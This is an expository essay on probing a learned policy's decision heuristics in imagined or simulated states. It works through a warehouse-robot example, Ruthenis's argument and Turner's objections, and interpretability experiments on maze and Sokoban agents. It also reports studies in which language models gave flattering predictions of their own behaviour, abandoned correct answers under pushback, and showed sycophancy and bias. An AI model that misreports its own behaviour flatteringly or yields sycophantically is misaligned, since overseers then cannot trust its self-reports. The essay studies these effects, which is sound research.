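# Testing a Learned Policy's Decision Heuristics in Simulated Hypothetical States

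## Heuristics, world models and two ways to test a decision rule

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Training adjusts the function's parameters, often millions of them, until the agent scores well. The resulting network may contain many small decision rules, each of which affects the agent's behaviour only in some situations. Knowing what these rules do helps predict how the agent will behave somewhere new. One way to find out is to run the agent until a situation triggers a rule, and watch what happens. Another is to make up a situation, apply the rule to it, and use a model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent followed the rule.

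A learned rule of this kind is a heuristic. Ruthenis (2022), in *Value Formation*, an essay on how agents might come to have values, defined a heuristic as a function that reads some inferred part of the world and recommends actions:

$$h: M_s \to A_s$$

Here $M_s$ is a subset of the variables in the agent's world model, and $A_s$ is a subset of the agent's available actions. The agent learned to take the action in that situation because doing so was correlated with higher reward during training. The function does not record why the action is good.

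A heuristic describes what the network does. A component is the part of the network that a researcher takes to implement the heuristic. It may be a set of channels, a direction in activation space, or a smaller policy within the larger one. A researcher can record a component or switch it off without knowing whether it implements the heuristic it is named after.

### A robot with two rules

A hypothetical robot that carries boxes around a warehouse has learned two rules in training, "go to the charger when the battery is low" and "detour around spills". On most days the rules don't apply at the same time, but they conflict when the charger is beyond a spill.

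What happens then depends on activation strength, which is how strongly a heuristic favours its action in a given state. In Ruthenis's model, heuristics write their strengths to a shared channel, and some function of its contents determines which heuristics drive behaviour. The strengths need not share a scale, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 will always lose to one whose strength ranges from 30 to 500.

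Suppose the charger rule has a strength of zero while the battery holds 20% or more, and 100 minus the remaining percentage below that. The spill rule has a strength of 90 whenever liquid lies across the robot's shortest route, and the stronger rule controls the robot. The charger is 20 metres down an aisle with a spill halfway along it, the route around the spill is 70 metres long, and the robot can travel 10 metres on each percent of charge.

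At 15% charge, the charger rule's strength is 85, so the robot goes round the spill and arrives with 8% left. At 5%, the strength is 95 and the robot drives through the spill. This is defensible, because going round would have left it stranded 20 metres short of the charger. At 8%, the strength is 92 and the robot again drives through the spill, although it has enough charge for 80 metres and the way round is only 70. This is a defect, and it appears only between 7% and 10%.

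A probe of one rule must determine whether the rule fires in a given state (that is, whether its strength rises above zero), what it recommends, and what happens if the agent follows it.

A live trial answers them by running the policy in the target environment, whose outcomes count as the truth for the test. This is the warehouse for the robot and the game for an agent that plays a video game, even though the game is itself software. Ruthenis calls this approach live-fire testing. The tester looks for a situation in which the heuristic favors its action, lets the policy take that action, and observes what happens. The warehouse staff could wait for a day when a spill and a low battery coincide, or they could create those conditions by draining the battery and pouring out some oil.

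Suppose the staff do this at 8% and the robot drives through the puddle. They learn that the charger rule fired and what it recommended, but much less about the spill rule. It may have fired at 90 and lost to the charger rule, or it may never have fired because the camera missed the puddle. The staff would need a recording of the network's internal activity to tell which happened. The live trial is still a very good way to learn about consequences, because it includes effects that nobody thought to model, such as oil on the wheels that makes the next robot skid. But it shows the consequences only for one state and for the rule that took control. To see what happens when the robot follows the spill rule at 8%, the staff would have to override the charger rule and run the trial again.

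In a simulated trial, the tester writes the state down (battery at 8%, spill at 10 metres, charger at 20), feeds it to each rule, and reads off the strengths, 92 and 90, and the two recommended routes. The tester then runs a model of the warehouse forward twice, once with each rule in control. Repeating this for every whole battery percentage from 20 down to 1 takes forty simulated runs, without spilling any real oil, and the results show the bad band of battery levels.

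A simulated trial is least reliable on the last question, what happens after the recommended action. Whether a rule fires and what it recommends are facts about the network, and a trial can get them right as long as the rule receives the invented state in the same form as a real one. What happens next depends on the warehouse, which the model may get wrong. If it treats wet floor like dry floor, both runs end safely at the charger, the charger rule gets there sooner, and the tester can't tell from the output that the comparison is worthless.

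### The model that stands in for the world

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this in the standard notation of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. At step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A world model approximates $p$ with a distribution $\hat{p}$.

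Applying the approximation repeatedly gives a rollout:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

The tester picks the starting state, and each prediction then feeds the next, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to all later predictions. Oh usefully reserves "trajectory" for a sequence that the real environment produced and "rollout" for an imagined one.

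In 1943, long before this notation existed, Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the world, on which they can try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the term "world model" back to him and reports that researchers have not agreed on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some use the term for any internal representation that captures regularities. Only the narrower sense is useful for testing a rule, because a tester needs a model that takes an action and returns a next state.

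Unlike Oh's simplest case, the team's formal set-up allows for the fact that an agent rarely has the true state. The agent receives a partial observation and infers the rest, as when the robot gets a patch of glare on a camera image and infers a spill. A tester can therefore insert a hypothetical state, one constructed for the test, either by doctoring the camera image or by writing the value "spill at 10 metres" directly into the robot's inferred picture of the warehouse. The direct method is easier and cleaner, but it skips perception, so it will never reveal a spill rule that fails because the camera misses clear liquids.

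Engineers can write a world model by hand, as they do for physics engines and most games, or train a network to predict what comes next from recorded experience. A hand-written simulator covers only what engineers know how to model, and few people could write down how a particular tyre behaves on a particular detergent. A learned model can learn this if its training data contain it.

Many learned models, though, are hard to use for probing rules. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 works on world models, most of them about systems that generate future images or scenes, and compared them with traditional simulators. Of the 163 papers that built a system, only 6 let users query object states or physical parameters while the model runs. This is a serious gap for a tester who has to set the battery to 8% and then read whether the wheels slipped, because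 a generated video gives neither value. Wang and colleagues also describe objects that appear or vanish without cause and identical actions that lead to different visible results at different times. They attribute these faults to the models sampling from patterns in the training data, with no step that solves for the physics. These problems don't rule out learned models as test beds, but a convincing picture is weak evidence that the rollout got the consequences right.

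The reliability of a test also depends on who runs it. Ruthenis considered an agent whose planner, the part that searches for actions that reach a goal, tests the agent's own heuristics in imagined situations. He argued from a toy model and ran no experiment. Such an agent can use only its own world model, so if that model contains a spill that isn't there, or lacks friction, the planner's conclusions about its own rules will contain the same mistake. Researchers who examine an agent from outside are better placed because they can read the network's activations, switch a component off, use a better simulator than the agent's own, and check a sample of the results in the warehouse.

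### Three kinds of "what if"

The question "What would the robot do if the battery were at 8%?" can mean at least three things, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a simulation has shown.

Someone may want to predict whether the robot will drive through the spill tomorrow, when its shift will probably bring it to that aisle with a low battery. The prediction depends partly on how likely that state is, and the robot's behavior tomorrow could show that it was wrong.

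An invented state doesn't have to be likely to be useful in a test. The tester can set the battery to 8% and put spills on all four sides of the robot, an arrangement that may never occur in the warehouse, and still learn something about the rule from the robot's response. Events in the warehouse won't confirm or refute the result unless somebody stages the scene.

A counterfactual concerns one past episode. Last Tuesday the robot drove through the spill with 8% battery and skidded into a shelf. Would it have reached the charger if the spill rule had taken control? To answer this, we have to keep everything else about that Tuesday the same, including the pallet that somebody happened to leave on the route around the spill. A new simulation with different random events only shows how such runs tend to go. Keeping the random events fixed requires separate methods.

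These roughly match the three levels of reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished and that Oh uses to introduce world models: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The difference between association and intervention is easy to underrate. Suppose the warehouse's low batteries mostly occur late in the day, when the cleaners mop. Low charge will then correlate with wet floors in the logs, and a prediction should use that correlation. A tester who sets the battery by hand breaks the link and has to decide separately whether the floor is wet. The terminology can also confuse readers. Ruthenis described his method as "running counterfactuals" on the heuristics, but he went on to describe testing in invented states.

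### Whether the network contains such rules

The robot has two distinct rules because the example was set up that way. A real network doesn't come with a list of rules, so calling something a "heuristic" is a hypothesis about how the network's behaviour can be divided into rules.

Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is one source of the hypothesis. It holds that a trained agent is best understood as a collection of shards, which are influences on its decisions shaped by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who has enjoyed the taste of sugar acquires a "juice shard" that is active in situations like those that led to juice before. A shard need not plan, and it may be inactive most of the time. Shards differ slightly from heuristics in Ruthenis's sense because they influence a planner rather than pick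 actions directly. The theory leaves open how much weight each shard has and how their influences combine. At the end of 2022, it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given network, which made shards hard to test.

At least one trained policy looks a good deal like the robot. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network whose training mazes always had cheese somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision point predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. This evidence is about the policy as a whole,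 and it is consistent with the policy having two tendencies that different contexts bring out.

Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese's location. Raising a single activation in one of these channels was often enough to send the agent to a location they chose. But moving the cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must have contained other components that made the agent seek cheese. Switching off only those 11 channels would therefore probably not remove the policy's cheese rule completely.

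The heuristic picture is a closer fit for language models that do arithmetic, but it is less useful there for this purpose. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers. The prompt "226-68=" matches the patterns of several neurons, each of which slightly raises the score of the answer 158. The paper classifies 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation as heuristics of this sort. But no single neuron determines the answer, so it is hard to say what "obeying" one would mean.

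In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, because single units tend to respond to several features at once. They treat any account of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and they prefer accounts that cover both what activates the component and what its activation leads to.

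Even a validated explanation may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how each one computed a simple logical function. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations. One response they consider is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or allow someone to control it, even if it isn't the unique true explanation. By that standard, the rule "go to the charger when the battery is low" has to predict what the component will do in states that weren't used to find the rule, but it doesn't have to be the one correct label for anything inside the robot.

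## How an agent could probe its own heuristics in imagination

An agent usually can't inspect its own network the way an outside researcher can. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis argued that an advanced agent would still need to work out what its heuristics do, and that running them on imagined situations would be an especially powerful way to find out.

His argument starts with an agent whose heuristics already work fairly well together. Training has just given the agent a planner, which takes the current state of the world model and a list of variables with target values, and returns the actions that would bring those variables closest to their targets. The obvious design would have the planner target the training reward and let it ignore the heuristics.

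Ruthenis thinks this would make the agent worse. The warehouse robot's rule "go to the charger when the battery is low" reflects the fact that robots with flat batteries deliver fewer boxes. But the robot's world model may not contain that fact. If the robot has only a tendency to turn towards the charger, it loses the benefit of the fact when the planner ignores the rule. Training adjusts a network in small steps that each improve performance straight away, so on this account it wouldn't make such a change.

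The planner therefore has to work alongside rules it can't read. Ruthenis expects it to have access to the world model and to the shared channel of activation strengths, because training favours a consistent format for both. Pooling information improves predictions (a cat nearby changes the odds of a mouse nearby), so separate detectors merge into one picture of the world. Heuristics that conflict, or that use each other's firing as a trigger, need a common place to register their strengths. He sees no similar pressure to give the heuristics' inner workings a consistent format. At 8% charge, the robot's planner could read "battery 8%", "spill at 10 metres" and the strengths 92 and 90, but not the formula that turns 8% into 92, or any reason for it.

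Training could fix this by making the heuristics readable, but it would have to do so for each one separately. Ruthenis thinks it would plausibly be faster to make the planner better at working out what the heuristics do. The planner would collect statistics on what each heuristic responds to, which ones fire together or suppress each other, and how the world model changes when the agent follows one of them.

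An agent that plans can probably already invent hypothetical states and use its world model to simulate what follows, so it can test its heuristics this way instead of waiting for real situations to trigger them.

This depends on Ruthenis's assumption that every heuristic reads from the world model. A spill rule that took its input straight from the camera would never respond to an imagined spill, and the planner could wrongly conclude that the robot had no such rule.

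### From a rule's behaviour to its goal

Ruthenis expects the planner to then work out what each rule is for. He represents a goal as a pair $(x, x^*)$, where $x$ is a variable in the world model and $x^*$ is its target value. He assumes that a rule activates more strongly as $x$ moves away from $x^*$. If obeying the rule keeps bringing $x$ back towards $x^*$, the planner can infer that $(x, x^*)$ is the rule's goal. The robot's charger rule activates more strongly as the battery drains below 20%, and obeying it ends with a full battery, so the planner would infer the goal "keep the battery full".

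But training rewarded delivered boxes, not full batteries. The rule survived because charged robots deliver more, yet the rule itself involves only the battery and the charger. Its effect on deliveries also depends on how many orders come in and whether someone has blocked an aisle. The planner's statistics will therefore link the rule closely to the battery and only loosely to deliveries.

Ruthenis argues that the planner will tend to recover a proxy like this, and may be unable to recover anything else if the world model doesn't represent the rewarded quantity. In his chess example, good methods for winning are the same whatever the player wants from the win, so probing an agent's chess heuristics would reveal the goal of winning but not why training produced those heuristics.

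An error at this stage could have large effects, because Ruthenis expects the planner to merge the inferred goals into broader ones and pursue those directly. He describes a man who grew up rich, with a taste for expensive cars and silk pillows, and later concludes that what he valued was status. The man can then swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without regret.

If the man is wrong about what he wants, he will pursue the wrong goal very competently. Ruthenis concedes that a planner could make such mistakes, because it can't check its conclusions against how the heuristics actually work, and several merged goals may fit the same set of rules.

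The result can also depend on which rules happen to fire first. In another of his examples, someone who lives where spiders are rare enjoys spider pictures and facts, and decides "I like spiders". They then move abroad and discover that being near one terrifies them. Imagined tests ought to help here, because picturing a spider on their arm before moving might have revealed the fear.

### Noises in a forest at night

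Alex Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, commented on the essay at length. Among other complaints, he said he couldn't picture a concrete case of a planner recovering hidden knowledge from a heuristic, and Ruthenis replied with an example.

Suppose someone is resting in an unfamiliar forest at night and hears crunching sounds nearby. A learned rule makes them suddenly alert and ready to fight, though they don't know why. Afterwards they think back over what they heard and how they reacted, and remember that an animal did attack. They can now put the rule into words, which makes it much more useful. They can teach it to a child, or avoid camping beside a waterfall whose noise would hide the sounds. If they also work out that the rule's goal is to avoid an ambush, they can watch for other signs, such as strange smells and movement in the grass.

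In this story the person learns from a live event. Ruthenis also claims that vividly imagining a scene both runs the world model forward and recreates the mental context in which the rule normally fires, so the rule fires as if the scene were real. When the person imagines the dark camp and the crunching, they feel alarmed and judge an attack more likely than their explicit knowledge alone would suggest.

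The forecast is better, but the person still doesn't know what produced it. To learn the rule, they would have to vary the scene, perhaps by imagining the same noise at noon, and notice when the alarm goes away. Ruthenis compares this to using thought experiments to work out one's own moral rules.

He concedes that the rule fires only if the imagined scene contains its triggers, and that a person planning a camping trip may not know to imagine noises. He also calls this an excruciatingly slow way to plan. The need to imagine the triggers is a worse limit for testing than for planning, because a tester most wants to find the rules that nobody suspects, and nobody will think to imagine their triggers. A live trial can run into those triggers by accident.

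### Turner's objections

The forest story is concrete, but it is about a person who can already reflect on their feelings. It doesn't show what the same process would look like in a neural network, so it only partly addresses Turner's complaint. His other objections were about whether an agent would need to probe itself at all.

Turner pointed out that heuristics already share some format if they all read from the world model and recommend actions. He also expected them to share machinery, since a network shouldn't need five heuristics that each work out, in slightly different ways, whether the other side of a room is reachable. Ruthenis agreed that the inputs and outputs share a format, but said this doesn't let the planner predict what a heuristic will do before it acts, and that no heuristic has a part that displays its purpose. He expected any shared machinery to be as idiosyncratic as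 the rest.

Turner also suggested that an agent could learn when its heuristics fire without deliberately testing them. This could happen if training teaches the agent to predict its future internal activity as well as its future observations. An agent that plans to walk straight out of a grocery store, but always stops to stare at the donuts, would come to expect to stop. Ruthenis answered that this would be a separate process modelling the heuristics from their outward behaviour, which doesn't make the heuristics themselves readable.

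That seems right, but it weakens the case for deliberate probing, since the planner could also use the predictor to learn when its rules fire. The predictor would probably be least reliable in situations unlike those in training, so the planner would still have a reason to run the rules directly in those situations.

Turner and Ruthenis disagreed most deeply about why the planner should be in charge. Turner thought it more likely that generalised heuristics give rise to the planner and then drive it. In reply, Ruthenis said he no longer thought that a collection of heuristics would start to work out the goal behind its rules on its own. He argued instead that training would push agents to do this, because it helps them cope in unfamiliar environments. Turner distrusted arguments that infer what training will produce from what it would favour.

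Neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question. The answer affects what an agent would do with the results of imagined tests much more than whether such tests work, because the charger rule responds the same way to an imagined 8% battery whichever part of the agent started the test.

### Language models that predict their own behaviour

In the closest experiments, a researcher describes a prompt to a language model, asks how it would respond, and then gives it the actual prompt. These experiments test whole policies, so success would not show that a model can identify one of its own rules.

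Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output or whether the answer would favour the short-term option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after further training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

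A model could predict its own behaviour by learning general facts about its habits, as an outsider might. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same kind of records of Llama 70B's behaviour that Llama itself was trained on. Llama still predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When they changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

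They suggested that the model might compute its answer internally and then extract the requested property, which would be quite similar to Ruthenis's proposal. But they tested only whether models had this kind of access, not how it worked. The models also did poorly with longer outputs such as stories.

Rudolf Laine and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on heuristics. As Jack Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked each one which rule it would use. Every model did only slightly better than chance.

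Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about newer models. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that, on 796 test items and without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its snap answers were.

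This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than Binder's result, because the rival models had no records of the target's behaviour to learn from. The forecasting prompt may also just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that the prompt spread the attention of another model, Qwen3-32B, more widely over the text, and suggest that this led to a broader analysis.

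In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models the harder task of predicting how often they behave in certain ways. They first measured each model's rates across the conditions of nine evaluations, such as how often it gave up a correct answer under pushback in each school subject, and then asked the model to predict them. The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

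When the model saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was close to zero, at 0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" correlated just as well with the measured rates, at 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves did better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the predicted rate was 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the question named the model instead of AI agents in general.

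The two results can be reconciled. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network computes the answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, so it can learn to report on that answer. But no single pass through the network contains a rate across many situations. A heuristic is also a pattern across many states, so to learn one, an agent would have to imagine many states, record its response to each and tally the responses, as Ruthenis proposed. A poor answer to "how often would you do this?" is therefore only weak evidence against his method.

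Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method closer to imagination. They generated scenarios similar to the real ones, ran each model on them, and used its behaviour there as the prediction. The average correlation was only 0.14, and basing the scenarios on the exact test questions didn't help (0.11). Only a set of scenarios about misbehaving agents did better, with a correlation of 0.56. The scenarios came from outside the models, so the experiment didn't test imagination itself. But it suggests that running the policy isn't enough if the invented situations differ from the real ones.

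They also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model's descriptions of itself were partly out of date. An agent that taught itself about its own rules could have the same problem. The evidence that models have privileged access to their own inner states is mixed, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes.

### Imagining a response and running it

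*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) best separates imagining a hypothetical case from running it. Christian and Mazor wrote several versions of 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. For each decision, one version left out the person's race and gender, and the others varied them. They scored each answer by the log-odds of "yes" against "no". GPT-4.1's score changed by an average of 3.85 when the prompt included race and gender.

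They then gave the model the full version and asked what it would have decided had it not known the person's race and gender. If the model could simulate itself in that state, the difference should have fallen to about zero. Instead it rose to 9.24, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a "yes" by about 10,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the difference rose from 1.34 to 5.46. When they put the redacted text into the same conversation and told GPT-4.1 to consider only that text, the difference was still 7.25.

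Both models did much better when they received the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted version. They mostly adopted that answer, and their decisions came closer to the truly blind ones than under any other instruction. But they didn't reliably consult a copy themselves. When they had a tool for calling one and were directly asked to estimate the blind decision, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

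This is a serious problem for the idea that vividly imagining a situation reproduces the real response, at least when the agent has to imagine not knowing something it knows. The agent's real situation influenced its response to the imagined one. Christian and Mazor expect the difficulty to persist in stronger models, because a more capable model also has a more capable self to simulate.

Ruthenis's planner would feed its rules the imagined state and read off how strongly they respond, instead of guessing. That is closer to calling the copy. But the copy worked because it had a separate context, and Ruthenis's argument doesn't guarantee that a planner could isolate its rules from the agent's actual circumstances. The evidence covers only two models, neither recent.

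### Agents with a perfect simulator

Even with accurate rollouts, an agent has to decide when to run them and what to conclude from them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that process both images and text. The models navigated rooms, moved objects with a robot arm and solved two kinds of grid puzzle. Before acting, they could try an action in an exact clone of the environment, so the simulator's predictions were correct.

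Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had access to the clone. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in nearly every case and had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of cases and rose from 47% to 48%, GPT-5-mini rose from 41% to 43%, and one model didn't change. Forcing the agents to simulate before each action made the results worse, and many of them got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning.

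These agents were testing actions, not their own heuristics, so the experiment bears on only half of Ruthenis's proposal, but it does show that reusing prediction machinery is harder than it sounds. Qian and colleagues also saw agents use the simulator to confirm a single guess, and a planner that has already decided what one of its rules is for could easily do the same. The paper recommends simulating several competing guesses and comparing the results. Still, the two GPT-5 models did gain slightly, and newer models may do better.

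### Imagined and real choices in people

Ruthenis drew his examples from human experience, but people's imagined choices don't reliably predict their real ones. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues had people choose between keeping money and sparing somebody else painful electric shocks. Participants were much more willing to keep the money when the choice was real than when they only imagined it. The difference shrank as the imagined version described the situation in more detail. This fits Ruthenis's claim that a vivid scene is more likely to trigger the real response.

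Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice would get a shock unless they pressed a button to shock another mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know this. When the choice seemed real, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only read about the choice and said what they would do. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict their real choice. In both experiments, people imagined they would be more reluctant to cause harm than they were, much like the models whose self-reports were flattering.

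People may also gain little from imagining alternatives to their past choices. In Yang and Gerstenberg's *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (2025), 60 people guided an agent across small grids in which certain tiles turned to quicksand 80% of the time. After each trip, one group planned a better route for that trip, another planned a route from a new starting point, and the rest continued without extra planning. The group that revised past trips crossed an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles per trip, against 4.82 for the group with new starting points, a difference within the margin of error. The group that revised past trips also did no better than the group that only made the trips.

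In a second study, 98 people also had to mark every tile on the grid as safe or unsafe. Those who had revised their routes got an estimated 0.24 more tiles right, with a 95% interval from 1.01 fewer to 1.48 more. They had taken the exercise seriously, since their imagined routes crossed fewer unsafe tiles than their real ones.

Yang and Gerstenberg consider several explanations, including the mental effort of simulating and the simplicity of the task, in which avoiding known quicksand was already a good strategy. The participants also got no feedback on their imagined routes, so they couldn't learn anything new about the grid from them. Similarly, a robot that imagines driving through a spill can't learn anything new about the floor. It can still learn something new about its own rules, because they are inside the robot and it can run them.

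## Isolating one component and recording its response

A researcher can also run the robot's rules on hypothetical states without asking the robot to imagine them. The researcher usually starts by guessing that some component, such as a handful of channels, implements a rule. They then make up many states, feed each one to the network and record how active the component is, which shows whether the rule fires. To find out how the rule affects the choice of action, they run the same states again with the component switched off or overwritten and compare the policy's action probabilities between the two runs.

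For a component $h$, an action $a$ and a state $s$, the component's contribution is

$$C_h(a, s) = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{-h}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{-h}$ is the policy with $h$ ablated, meaning switched off or set to a neutral value. A positive number means that the component makes the action more likely in that state. A component's contributions to all the available actions add up to zero, so if it promotes one action it must hold others back.

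At 8% charge, the robot's charger rule beats its spill rule by 92 to 90, so the robot drives through the spill with probability 1. Ablating the charger rule lets the spill rule win and reduces that probability to 0, so the charger rule contributes 1 to driving through. Ablating the spill rule changes nothing, because it was already losing, so it contributes 0 to the detour. At 15% charge, the spill rule wins and contributes 1 to the detour, while the charger rule contributes 0 to driving through. The spill rule's contribution at 8% would also be 0 if it had never fired, so a researcher needs to record its strength as well as ablate it to tell the two cases apart.

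Most trained policies output probabilities, so each rule's contribution is less all-or-nothing. If the robot chose each route with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the strength of the rule favoring it, it would drive through the spill 88% of the time at 8% charge. The charger rule would then contribute 0.88 to driving through, and the spill rule would contribute 0.12 to the detour.

### What to put in the component's place

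The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the most common ways to switch a component off. Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Interchange ablation replaces it with the component's activity on a different input.

Suppose the charger rule's average strength over a month is 4. At 8% charge, zero ablation and mean ablation both make the robot follow the spill rule. Interchange ablation can test more specifically whether the component encodes the battery level. If it does, the robot should go round the spill when given the strength recorded at 15% charge, and still drive through when given the strength recorded at 5%.

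The methods can give different results in a real network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places the possible replacement values on a single scale, with zero and the dataset average as different doses of the same treatment. If a channel's normal resting value is 4, setting it to 0 may push it into a range that carries information for later layers. An ablation result therefore depends on both the component and the replacement value, so a component's measured contribution is hard to interpret without knowing which value the researcher used.

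### A policy at every square of a maze

Mini and colleagues used this method on the maze-solving network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. At each step, the policy receives an image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. The researchers placed the agent on every free square in turn, ran the policy once on each resulting image, and drew an arrow on that square. The arrow's horizontal part was the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part was the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. The finished map shows what the policy would do anywhere in the maze, including in dead ends the agent might never enter in an ordinary run.

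The game engine served as an exact world model in these experiments. It drew the constructed states as the policy would see them in play and determined the result of each move. Any unexpected result therefore came from the network. A researcher using a learned model of a warehouse would also have to consider whether errors in that model caused the result.

Mini and colleagues had picked out their eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye, so they tested whether the channels carry the cheese's location. They replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze and checked the policy's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when its cheese was in the same place. If the channels carried only the location, the 11% figure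 should have been close to zero.

A stricter comparison gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Most of the cheese channels' effect therefore did not depend on where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues accept that this is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, though they point out that the same average could come from many tiny changes or from a few at crucial squares.

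To measure how well their edits could redirect the agent, they removed the cheese and set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the position that corresponded to a target square. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of a correct step was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all eleven channels. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step path exactly in only about 3% of runs, although it could still arrive after a wrong turn. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the policy's tendency to head for that corner still had an effect.

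The effect of subtracting a component doesn't always predict the effect of adding it. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

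In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector changed the policy's behaviour in the same way as hiding the cheese. The edit may therefore have stopped the network from detecting the cheese while leaving the cheese-seeking rule intact. Disabling the rule could produce the same behaviour, but the difference matters for predicting what the rule would do with a different input.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

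In the maze study, researchers could spot promising channels by looking at them. More often they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the situation from the network's activity. Two groups used probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network learned by trial and error and had no explicit world model, yet it seemed to plan ahead.

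In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that, for each square, the network tracks the direction in which it will next push a box off the square and the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if either ever happens. Their probes read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square. A probe can learn to work out the answer itself, so they also trained probes on the raw board. Those probes did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed most of the answer.

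The comparison is necessary because a powerful enough probe can find almost anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises this problem with an experiment on a language model trained only on the moves of a board game. Nonlinear probes recovered the full state of the board from the model's activations, but the probes may have computed that state themselves. Editing the model's internal representation of the board gave better evidence, because the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

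Bush and colleagues ran the same kind of check. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In the box levels, the network pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases.

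Random vectors of similar size also sent the player the long way in 28% to 34% of cases and sent boxes the long way in 4% to 32%. Some random vectors worked much better than others. An edit that succeeds a third of the time may therefore not be evidence of what a component does, and its success rate is hard to interpret without a random-vector control.

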